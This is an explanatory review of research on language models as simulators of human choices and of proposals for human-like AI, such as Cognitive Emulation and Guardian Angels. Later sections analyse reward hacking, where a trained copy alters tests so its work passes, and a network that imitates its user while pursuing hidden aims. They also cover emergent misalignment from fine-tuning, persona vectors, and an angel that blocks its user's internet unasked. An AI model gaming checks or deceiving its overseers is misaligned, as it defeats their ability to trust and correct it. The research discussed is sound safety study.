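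Researchers can also check whether values and behaviour are related in simulated people as they are in real people. They correlate each value with each behaviour, for example the importance of tradition with donations to religious charities, separately for real and simulated people, and compare the two sets of correlations. A simulator can match the human correlations and still get the amounts wrong, since doubling every simulated donation leaves the correlations unchanged.

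### Gambles and the assumption that people are rational

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 9,831 choices between gambles, each of which at least 15 people had answered. The models predicted what a person would choose. Most also estimated the share of people choosing each gamble and made the choice themselves.

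The rational benchmark was expected value, the average payout over many plays. A 60% chance of $10 has an expected value of $6, so it beats a certain $5, though a cautious person might prefer the $5. People's choices correlated at 0.48 with this benchmark. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before predicting those choices, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the benchmark and only 0.61 with what people chose. GPT-4o's own choices were about as rational as its predictions. When it was asked to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were closer to people's choices than when it was asked to predict people.

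When the models wrote out their reasoning, they also gave the same answer to a given problem every time, which amounts to predicting that everyone will make the same choice. For Llama 3 70B, reasoning raised the correlation between its predictions and people's choices from 0.53 to 0.62, but it increased the mean squared error from 0.11 to 0.16.

People may not notice this error. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked models to infer someone's preferences from a choice between sets of objects, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97. Psychologists had already found that people expect others to be more rational than they really are. A simulator that overestimates people's rationality in the same way could seem accurate to a human judge and still predict human choices badly.

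Developers have since replaced all five models, but newer ones have not clearly solved the problem. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments, and compared base models, which have had only pre-training, with their post-trained versions. The base model predicted people's responses better in almost every comparison. Its advantage was small, on average 0.11 standard deviations over models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 over those trained to reason. But for instruction-following models in Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

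Overconfidence explains only part of this, because it wouldn't change which answer a model favours, and after post-training the favoured answer matched people's choices less often. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the shortcuts and biases that base models pick up from human text. For this reason, some builders of simulators avoid post-trained models. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), for example, describes fine-tuning base models instead.

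Describing the participant did not help either. When Binz and colleagues added facts such as age, education and clinical diagnosis to the prompt, predictions of individual responses changed by at most 0.02 standard deviations. The models already had the participant's earlier choices in the experiment, so the description may have added little new information.

### Which patient gets the kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the same pairs of patients that earlier studies had given to people. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all now out of date.

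When patients differed in only one respect, the models mostly agreed with the human majority about age and drinking, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They agreed less reliably about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents.

Larger differences appeared when the facts conflicted. People tended to prioritize age over drinking, while many models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. People usually did too, but could choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. A simulator can therefore agree with people about each fact separately and still decide hard cases differently because it weighs the facts differently.

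The models' answers also showed less disagreement than people's. Across 14 pairs of patients, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, close to the split in the example of Ana and Carl. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Critics object that it is unfair to compare one model's repeated answers with the answers of many people. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult one model repeatedly, so the comparison reflects how people would use it. But the objection is reasonable if the model is supposed to represent a single physician.

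When given the option of flipping a coin to express indecision, people used it across most of the scenarios, but the models rarely did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

Fine-tuning helped the models predict people's choices, but helped less with predicting when people were undecided. The researchers trained four open-weight models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on 10 more from each. The best, Qwen-3-14B, went from 58% to 77% correct. A decision tree trained on the same decisions reached 78%, so the language model's broad knowledge gave it no advantage in this narrow task. After training with the coin-flip option, the models did use it, but in over 60% of those cases the person had made a choice. The models also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person was undecided.

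### Simulating a population's values

A language model that simulates single choices poorly might still capture how values relate to one another. Yehudai and colleagues tested this with seven models and over five million questions. They used Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as tradition and conformity, tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict.

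The researchers prompted each model to hold one of the ten values, then gave it a 40-item values questionnaire and five tests of personality and behaviour, including decisions about charity. They combined the answers into a simulated population. Up to 53% of real people have no single dominant value, so the most successful mixture included answers from the model without a value prompt to represent them.

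To compare the simulated values with human ones, the researchers drew a map of each, with related values close together. They rotated and rescaled one map to fit the other, then scored how closely the two matched. The average score was 83 out of 100 with the best mixture and 79 when all ten values had equal weight. The links between values and behaviour matched less well, with an average correlation of 0.59 between the human and simulated patterns. The average correlation fell to 0.42 when the models received a completed values questionnaire instead of a description. A record of someone's answers may therefore not help unless the model can work out what the answers imply.

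These results support using language models to study broad patterns, such as which values accompany generosity. They are weaker evidence that a model can substitute for a person. Someone who "greatly values power" is extreme, and neither measure penalises a population made up largely of extreme characters. The models may also have learned the theory from psychology texts, so they could reproduce the circle without predicting well what a particular person would do.

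### Decisions that depend on other people

Language models have particular trouble simulating people who must guess what others will do. For instance, a diner choosing between two unfamiliar restaurants may take a queue as a sign of good food, but only if the people in it seem well informed. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) studies a purchasing game in which buyers act in sequence, a crowdfunding game, and a simpler task of estimating demand for a product.

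They propose a two-stage remedy. In context formation, the prompt explains how the experiment works so that the model understands the task accurately. In context navigation, the prompt guides the model's reasoning about that task, for example about what to infer from other players' actions. The researchers tried each stage alone and both together on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models needed both stages to match people's decisions in the two games, but only the first in the demand task. Models that reasoned better needed less guidance but still needed a full description of the task, so some errors came from sound reasoning about a misunderstood task.

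The remedy is useful for diagnosing failures, but a researcher who tells the model how to think about other players supplies part of the theory of human behaviour that the simulation was supposed to provide. In a situation nobody has studied, there would be no human results to show whether the guidance was right.

No comparable published test seems to cover the leading chatbots of late 2026. More capable chatbots may not be better simulators, given the growing gap that Binz and colleagues found in the Qwen family.

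### Centaur, a model trained on ten million choices

The best-known attempt to train a simulator is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained it on Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments on gambling, memory, learning, planning and other topics. They rewrote each participant's session as text, including the instructions, each question and the key the person pressed.

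Centaur starts from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers froze its weights and added 0.15% as many new ones. They trained only the new weights to predict the keys people pressed, ignoring errors on the rest of the text.

Centaur was tested on the 10% of participants kept out of its training data. Its average log score was 0.44 (lower is better), compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

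Centaur also did better on some experiments outside its training data. One replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. Centaur scored 0.51 on it and the specialised model 0.61, where lower is better. Another experiment offered three options in a game that had previously had two, and a third tested logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

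Binz and colleagues ran a harder test by letting Centaur play on its own, feeding its choices back into the prompt. In a game with two slot machines, it averaged 54.1 points, while people averaged 52.8. In a planning game, it reproduced both the average and the range of human strategies. In a task that involved guessing other players' moves, it was right 64% of the time about humans and 35% of the time about an artificial player. Human participants had also been better at predicting humans.

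### What Centaur's critics found

Predicting a person's next choice can be much easier than behaving like a person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines that swap their odds halfway through a game. Suppose a player chooses one machine for 55 rounds, notices the change and chooses the other for the remaining 45. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices. But a simulated player that followed this rule would choose the same machine in all 100 rounds.

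Centaur showed a milder form of this weakness. It predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but adapted less well than Llama when it played alone. In some runs it never switched. In the other slot-machine game, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Centaur did not, even though its average winnings in the original study had been close to people's. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, it made many more errors than people.

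Namazova and colleagues also point out that the original comparison put the specialised models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such models to each participant separately, but the comparison used one set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could adapt to each person using their earlier choices.

Much of Centaur's advantage seems to come from seeing a participant's earlier choices. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it beat specialised models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on other tasks without the earlier choices. In a similar check on two experiments, Centaur's developers had found that when it saw each question separately, it only matched the specialised models.

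Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on four tasks after removing the instructions, removing everything except the keys pressed, or replacing the instructions with an order always to press J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two of the four when it saw only the keys. They conclude that it relies on superficial patterns and doesn't understand the instructions.

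The false order is weaker evidence than it looks, because the transcript still showed a person pressing other keys, and a good predictor of that person should have ignored the order too. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text in every case, so it made some use of the task. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thinks the critique does not invalidate the wider programme but does shift the burden of proof.

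Whether the shortcut matters depends on the purpose. It is reasonable to predict a familiar person's next choice from their habits, but a simulator that decides for a physician in a new case has to respond to the facts about the patients.

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested Centaur for behaviour that no person could produce. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and gave reaction times of one millisecond when prompted to. The digits were presumably still in the prompt, where a language model can look them up. Bowers concludes that Centaur can't be trusted beyond its training data.

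The original team has published little in direct reply. Live Science asked the researchers about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no response by publication. The 2026 study of post-training comes closest to a reply. In it, Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on new tasks from Psych-201. Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This is evidence against the claim that Centaur merely memorised its training experiments, but it doesn't settle Xie and Zhu's objection, because a tendency to repeat choices could also carry over to new tasks.

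Another challenge is that models may reach similar accuracy without Centaur's training. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models information about the structure of one planning task, without training them on it. These models fit human choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

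Newer simulators try to correct some of these faults. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (November 2026) presents Chiron, whose training data include more than a million individual decisions. Its makers also set it the task of matching the averages and spread of behaviour in groups of people, and the effects of experimental treatments on those groups. A simulator that always gives the typical answer would fail this task.

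### An accurate predictor that nobody can read

Even a perfect simulator of this kind would be a black box. Centaur combines Llama's 70 billion weights with about 100 million new ones, and none is labelled as a concern for fairness or a dislike of losses. Explaining a chatbot by its resemblance to Centaur would therefore rely on another opaque network.

An accurate black box can still help researchers find a readable rule. Binz and colleagues showed this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, who varied in reliability, had rated each one positively. A language model given the data generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Written as a formula, this rule fitted the choices better than the theories in the original study but much worse than Centaur.

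The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. They replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the new formula fitted as well as Centaur. The formula is simple enough for anyone to follow, but it covers one kind of choice with eight ratings to consider, and a person had to work out what the choices that Centaur alone had predicted had in common.

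## Proposals to build AI that thinks or acts as a person would

Researchers built Centaur to study people, not to act for them. Other proposals would have an AI act by copying human thought or behaviour, in the hope that people could trust it where they can't trust an ordinary chatbot. Some would copy the steps by which people think, so that anyone could inspect those steps. Others would copy what a particular person would do, even though the copy would be opaque.

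### Copying the steps of human thought

Conjecture, a London start-up, proposed an inspectable design called Cognitive Emulation in February 2023. If such a system played chess well, it would do so for the same reasons that people do. Strong human players recognise patterns, consider a few moves and can usually explain their plan. A neural network that learned chess on its own may play better, but its makers can't list the reasons for its moves.

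The aim is to emulate thought processes, not neurons. A step may run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as its output is what a person's reasoning would produce and nothing else happens unnoticed.

Conjecture calls computation that nobody understands "Magic", a label it applies to most machine learning and much of human intuition. A useful system would probably need some Magic, but its designers would use as little as possible and record where it is and why they needed it. The programming language Rust works similarly. It prevents certain memory errors by default, and programmers who want to bypass this protection must mark that part of the code "unsafe", so anyone looking for such an error knows where to start.

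The kidney example shows the limits of this bookkeeping. Suppose a language model reads each patient's notes and estimates the years of life a transplant would add, and ten lines of ordinary code then apply the tallying rule. The code is readable, so all the Magic is in the estimate. But if the model gives higher estimates to patients whose notes mention children, parents gain an advantage that the written rule doesn't give them, and the system's record shows only "years gained: 12". The design makes it clear that the estimate is the part to test, but someone still has to think of deleting only the mentions of children from the notes and checking whether the estimate changes.

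Conjecture also wants to keep these systems within human abilities. People discovered many of GPT-3's capabilities only long after its release, and laws and workplace rules assume limits on what one person can do. The test of success is whether designers can replace the people in a scheme with emulations without breaking the scheme or drastically changing how it behaves.

Conjecture expects that developers can largely separate the ability to reason from emotions, values and desires, so the emulation would not copy a person's values. A user could then direct the system to a task, much as an employer directs a worker. If the separation works, nobody needs to ask which values the machine has learned. The result depends on the user's values, and Conjecture concedes that a malicious or negligent user could still do great harm. It is also unclear how complete the separation could be. Before a system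 can choose between Ana and Carl, someone has to supply a view of how much dependents count.

### Objections to Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture withheld most technical details because other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI. Readers asked for an example of a building block that was powerful and understandable, and for one experiment that would count as part of the programme. Without these, outsiders couldn't judge whether the plan was feasible, let alone check that it was safe. Critics also expected the company to keep any finished system private, which would leave the public to trust that it was safe, as with any closed model.

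Understanding a system today may not reveal what it will be able to do later. Critics compared this to understanding a two-year-old's brain perfectly and still being unable to predict that person's abilities at thirty. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of Conjecture, conceded in an interview that he expected someone could make an emulation superhuman just by changing some of its settings, and that the argument for its safety would then fail.

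The design also makes systems less capable, which Conjecture illustrated with chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, needed a lot of custom human work. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, is far stronger and in some sense simpler. If other kinds of work are like chess, a developer who insists on understanding every part will fall behind one who doesn't. Critics asked whether the plan could succeed unless governments banned the alternative.

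Conjecture also appealed to human institutions, writing that people have a lot of experience in building safe and beneficial systems at human levels of ability. One commenter replied that companies and economies often fail at this, and gave the race between AI developers as an example. *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* makes a weaker claim. It argues that AIs with human-like minds would understand ethics well, but that nobody could rely on them to behave ethically under pressure, any more than people can rely on each other. But as long as their abilities were also comparable to ours, police and other investigators would have a good chance of stopping the ones that broke the law.

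That protection weakens when one mind runs in many copies. Suppose a hospital committee of five decides by majority, and each member is independently wrong 10% of the time. The committee errs only when at least three members are wrong at once, which happens about 0.9% of the time. Replacing one member with a perfect emulation doesn't change that rate. But if copies of a single physician replace all five, they share the same blind spots, and the committee could be wrong 10% of the time. The five replacements together would fail the swap test, even though each would pass it alone.

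### From thought processes to "AI macros"

By July 2023 the plan had become more concrete and more modest. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes libraries of "AI macros", automated procedures for human-level tasks, supported by models trained for specific purposes. Developers would use language models sparingly, and a person would stay involved throughout. Users could read the steps in ordinary language and edit them when an answer was wrong.

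This resembles the editable kidney rule that Keswani and colleagues want, but it covers office work in general rather than one decision. The introduction promises "guarantees about what the system will do, why it will do it", but reports no tests of whether the macros reason as people do. A readable workflow can show which component drafted an email and which one checked it, but if a language model wrote the draft, why it produced those words is as obscure as it is with any chatbot. Conjecture accepts that such systems would be less powerful than the superintelligence other companies were pursuing, and that the risk of misuse would remain even if the design worked.

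### Copying what one person would do

In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern (2025) proposed training a language model to be the digital twin of a single user, a design that doesn't require the model to be interpretable. A Guardian Angel would screen messages for scams, direct other AI agents and write on the user's behalf, while the user decided what was worth doing. The essay, revised in 2026, gives fairly detailed instructions for building one.

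It starts with a model that can imitate many kinds of writer. Gwern thinks that training chatbots to please the average rater makes them worse at this. Gwern says GPT-3 seemed to understand Gwern's writing better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro does in 2026, although the newer model is about a hundred times larger. This is one writer's impression, but it fits Binz and colleagues' finding that post-training makes models worse at predicting people.

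The developer then trains the model on the user's emails, chats and other writing, with the same objective as in pre-training, so it learns to predict what the user would write next. Training never stops, and the weights keep changing as new text arrives, so the model retains corrections after the conversation ends. This is called dynamic evaluation, an older technique that Gwern wants to revive. Mixing in a little general text keeps the model from losing its other skills.

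The angel also asks the user questions, because everyday records are repetitive and contain little about what someone would do in an unusual situation. Gwern suggests training several versions of the model and using their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. If three versions estimate the chance that the user would accept an invitation at 95%, 90% and 20%, the angel should ask the user and then train on the answer. If all three estimates are 95%, it can go ahead without asking. Over time the questions should drop to a few hard ones a day.

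Asking matters because an imitator's errors can compound. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and at each step the angel has a 1% chance of departing from what its user would do. The user's records cover only situations that the user got into, so after one departure the angel may be lost. If every later step then goes wrong too, the expected number of wrong steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} \left(1 - 0.99^{t}\right) \approx 37$$

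If the user corrects each departure before the next step, the expected number of departures is 1. DAgger, a training method that Gwern cites, works similarly. The imitator acts, the expert says what to do in the situations the imitator has reached, and the imitator is trained on the answers. However, DAgger's mathematical guarantees are only relative to the best imitator that the learner's type of model allows, which may still imitate the expert poorly.

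Gwern planned a first prototype for summer 2026, using a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters and about a gigabyte of Gwern's text, including more than a million chat messages. One measure of success is how well the model predicts recent comments it hasn't seen. A harder test is whether it can turn a one-sentence topic into an essay that Gwern would publish without heavy revision. Gwern's essay describing the plan reports no results yet.

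Biddulph (2026), in *A human simulator is a minimal example of a capable, aligned AI*, considers what would follow if anyone could be copied this way. A pre-trained model already approximates many people, so a little extra training might make it a robust simulator of one particular person. Biddulph assumes that the simulator can perform any mental task as that person would, but faster, more cheaply, and in many copies at once. Tests of simulation accuracy so far give little support for such a strong assumption.

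### In what sense the copy is aligned

Biddulph writes that a simulator would, in some sense, be "trivially aligned" to the person it simulates. If a machine does whatever the physician would do, nobody has to write down how the physician weighs dependents against waiting time. Gwern similarly calls an angel trustworthy because it shares its user's values "by definition".

Gwern says users can trust the model as much as they trust themselves, as long as it captures their values, preferences and beliefs. A definition can't show that a particular model does this, so somebody has to check. Gwern thinks only the user can judge, by tracking over time how well the angel predicts the user's words and how much its drafts need editing. A draft reply, *screencasts could be scalable data evals for single user*, suggests a test for people who haven't written much. The tester replays part of a browsing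 session that the model hasn't seen, perhaps ten posts on Twitter, and checks whether the model can predict the user's choices among them. These tests all measure prediction, so an opaque network that mimicked the tallying rule would pass the equivalent test for kidneys.

Correctly predicting what a person would do does not give an AI permission to do it. An angel might block its user's internet access after 8 p.m. because the user would probably have done so anyway, but many people would object to a machine doing it for them.

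Alignment to one person is also much narrower than alignment with human values. A faithful copy of a fraudster would commit fraud, and a copy of the surgeon woken at 3 a.m. would be just as groggy. Gwern wants angels to be free of any constitution imposed by their developer, and writes that the user's ethics are not the developer's problem. That protects users from manipulation by the company that runs the model, but it doesn't protect the people those users deal with.

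Gwern and Biddulph both acknowledge limits or dangers in their proposals. Gwern says that angels solve the problem of delegation only "weakly", and that they can't solve alignment in general or supervise millions of superintelligent AIs. Angels would also hold their users' most sensitive data, so Gwern recommends tamper-proof servers and encrypted connections. Biddulph expects human simulators to be safer than the AIs now expected, but warns that powerful ones could be "very harmful and destabilizing" and wants a society-wide discussion of how to deploy them.

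### Trust in the process and trust in the product

In 2023, Conjecture distinguished between trusting the process that produces an AI and understanding the AI itself. Some people regard an uploaded mind, a hypothetical copy of a human brain running on a computer, as relatively safe because a faithful copy should act as the person would. They trust the copying process, but the upload would still be a black box. Cognitive Emulation is meant to produce a system that people can understand, so that they don't have to rely on the process that made it.

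| Design | What developers copy | Reason to trust it | What could go wrong unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded mind | The workings of a brain | The copying process is faithful | Errors in the copying |
| Cognitive Emulation | Steps of reasoning | People can read the product | Magic inside a step |
| Guardian Angel or human simulator | A person's recorded words and choices | It predicts the person well | Different workings that give the same answers |

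A trained imitator is opaque, like an upload, and its supporters also defend it by pointing to how they would make it. Uploading would copy whatever produces a person's choices, so the copy should choose for the same reasons even in a situation that nobody had recorded. But training copies only the choices. It adjusts a network until its predictions match the record, regardless of how the network produces them. A physician's angel could therefore have learned either the tallying rule or the scoring rule, since the two agree on nearly every past case.

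The training objective is also insensitive to rare decisions, which may be the ones that matter most. Suppose the record contains a million of the user's choices, ten of which were about whether to betray a confidence, and the user kept the secret every time. One angel gives keeping the secret a probability of 99% in each case, and another gives it 50%. If they are otherwise identical, their average log scores differ by

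$$\frac{10\,(\ln 0.99 - \ln 0.5)}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.000007$$

A developer would probably not notice. It helps that the angel can ask its user about a hypothetical secret, but the answer shows what the user expects to do, and people can be wrong about themselves.

Some AI safety researchers fear a worse failure, in which the network develops its own aims and imitates its user only while doing so serves those aims. They disagree about whether training a network to imitate could cause this failure, but a good prediction score would not rule it out.

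### Rewarding results instead of likeness

A perfect copy can do only what its original can do, so its owners have a reason to improve it. Gwern wants an angel whose work resembles the user's but is better, and aims for a hundredfold increase in productivity. Gwern also argues that competition favours removing people from the work altogether, because a programmer who reviews the output of ten AI agents will never be as valuable as 10,000 agents that need no review. Biddulph assumes a world in which all the most capable AIs are pure human simulators, but acknowledges that developers could simply use reinforcement learning.

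Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely if they earn a high reward, whether or not the person would have taken them. Developers can add a penalty for moving away from the person's behaviour. The best policy under a common form of this compromise is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{person}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{person}}(a)$ is the probability that the person takes action $a$, $r(a)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a programmer whose software fails a test nearly always fixes the fault, but one time in a hundred quietly alters the test instead. Altering the test is the surer way to pass, so suppose it earns one more point of reward. With $\beta = 1$, the trained copy alters the test about 3% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$ it does so 60% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ more than 99% of the time. All three began as accurate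 copies of the same mostly honest programmer.

Gwern mainly hopes to get better work by giving the angel more time to think, such as by having it brainstorm, criticise its drafts and revise them. The pressure this creates is gentler if a good imitation of the user's taste picks the winning draft, and more like reinforcement learning if an outside test does. If the angel tries 100 solutions, each with a 1% chance of altering the test, there is a 63% chance that at least one does, and that one will pass.

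The angel would also direct other AI agents, which might be ordinary models trained to get results. Its user would then depend on a copy of themselves to notice misconduct by systems more capable than the user.

### Situations that no person has faced

Even without reinforcement learning, a copy would meet situations that its original never faced. Nobody has worked alongside thousands of copies of themselves, or answered messages around the clock at many times human speed, so there is no record of how a person behaves in these conditions to train the copy on or compare it with. Conjecture claims only that people know roughly the conditions in which human thinking works tolerably well, and gives this as its reason for staying within them.

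AI may not need to be human-like to be safe. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". A developer who accepts this doesn't need to model an AI on a person, but still needs evidence about how it will behave on those inputs, some of which will be new.

Attacks are one source of new inputs. Gwern speculates that an angel would be harder to hijack than a chatbot, because it would know whose angel it was and would treat a command in an email as something a stranger had written. But people fall for scams too. The essay describes a great-aunt who no longer trusted herself to deal with scammers, so she stopped answering her phone and had her daughter screen all her calls. A faithful copy of her would be fooled as easily as she would. To protect her, an angel would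 have to keep her values but improve on her judgement, so it would need to know which of her choices express what she wants and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that nobody can work this out from her behaviour alone.

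## Explaining a chatbot as a human-like character

Gwern and Biddulph want to train a model to copy one known person. Marks and colleagues think an ordinary chatbot already simulates a character that exists only in the text the model produces. If they are right, people can predict what a chatbot will do much as they predict each other, and a developer can change its values by changing the character.

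### From "Simulators" to the persona selection model

The idea spread through "Simulators", a 2022 essay by a writer known as janus. The essay distinguishes the simulator, a network that has learned to continue any text, from the people who appear in the text. The network can represent what those people want without wanting anything itself.

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues named this idea the persona selection model, crediting it to janus and several other writers. In their version, the Assistant's traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. The characters a model can simulate include machines as well as people. Features related to chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are often active when a model talks to a user.

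Some of the evidence comes from odd remarks that no developer would have asked for. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock goal in stories about AI takeover. These examples show that models draw on their training text, which hardly anyone disputes. Marks and colleagues go further by predicting how training on one task will change behaviour on others.

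### Training as evidence about a character

For each training example, they ask what sort of character would give this reply to this prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. In its simplest form, this is Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{prompt, reply}) \propto P(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt, character})\, P(\text{character})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is decent and a 1% probability that it is malicious. When asked for ordinary code, a decent programmer leaves a security hole one time in a hundred, and a malicious one half the time. After one example of insecure code, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to 34%, and after two it rises to 96%. That probability affects everything the Assistant writes, including advice about marriage. But if the user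 had asked for insecure code to show to a class, both kinds of programmer would supply it, and the probability would stay at 1%.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues accidentally discovered an effect like this, which they called emergent misalignment, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 6,000 examples were enough to make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. The answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course.

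Developers can use the same principle to prevent the damage, through a method called inoculation prompting. They rewrite the training prompts to ask for the bad behaviour, so producing it no longer suggests bad character. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

This arithmetic is too simple, though. It would make malice nearly certain after 6,000 examples, yet most of the model's answers were still harmless. A malicious character might often behave well, but the training data also fit a character who is decent about everything except code. Under Bayes' rule, general malice is more probable only if characters of the second kind are rarer than malicious ones in the text the model learned from. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as only this kind of updating.

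### What changes inside the model

If training changes the character, researchers should find a matching change in the model's activations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for this change by using sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after harmful fine-tuning. They found several "misaligned persona" features. One, which they called the toxic persona feature, controlled the misbehaviour most strongly, and they could use it to predict whether a model would misbehave. According to Marks and colleagues, this feature also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples made the model behave well again.

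A simpler method is to have a model answer under an "evil" instruction and then under a kind one, and subtract the average activations:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{h}_{\text{kind}}$$

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns in a model's activations that control its character traits. Adding the pattern for evil to the activations makes the model behave worse. Harmful fine-tuning moves the activations in the same direction as an instruction to be evil does, which suggests that training and instructions act on the same pattern.

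*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examines where persona features come from. In four open-weight models, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those for being an assistant. Turning up a single feature in a well-behaved model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

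But fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably make the models misbehave, while fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as instructions and replies did. This fits the persona account if only replies, and not stories about villains, are evidence about the Assistant. Yet Tice and colleagues, whom Marks and colleagues cite, found that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AIs to pre-training made the resulting assistant behave worse. Perhaps stories affect the Assistant only when they are about AIs. Researchers could check this by rewriting Vetter and colleagues' villains as AIs and repeating the training.

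Nadaf tested cause and effect in both directions on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read identical replies twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful. Since the words were the same, the difference in activations reflected who was supposedly speaking. Nadaf reduced these differences to a few directions $u_i$, which were similar across four unrelated subjects, and removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice:

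$$h' = h - \sum_i (u_i \cdot h)\, u_i$$

This step reduced the share of misaligned answers from the fine-tuned model from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions instead left 27.5% misaligned. Adding the reckless pattern to the original model, which had received no harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, depending on how strongly the pattern was added.

The result is striking but hard to interpret, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to be learning, so Nadaf may have removed its ability to portray any reckless adviser. When Nadaf removed the directions only after training, misalignment fell by about a third, so either other parts of the network also contribute or the later intervention is weaker. The directions also came from a model that had already been post-trained, so the experiment can't show that pre-training created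 them.

### A side effect of optimisation

Nadaf contrasts the persona account, which treats training as evidence about a speaker, with what the paper calls accumulation. On this second account, training changes whatever weights help with the narrow task. Some of those weights also affect unrelated behaviour, so the misbehaviour spreads as a side effect, without any judgement about character.

Soligo and colleagues offer another explanation based on optimisation, which *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) includes in its survey of the field. They argue that a model learns to behave badly in general more easily than to behave badly on only one task. That could be because a general change is simpler, whether or not it amounts to a character.

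The accounts differ on what should happen when the words stay the same but the apparent intention changes. If training is evidence about a speaker, insecure code should do more harm than the same code presented as a lesson. Nadaf found a small effect in this direction at the first training step, which raised the probability of misaligned answers about 7% more for the insecure version. But a step on harmless conversation raised it more than either. After 375 steps, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned in the models trained on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% in those trained on the lesson. The contrast reported by Betley and colleagues was missing or even reversed in this model.

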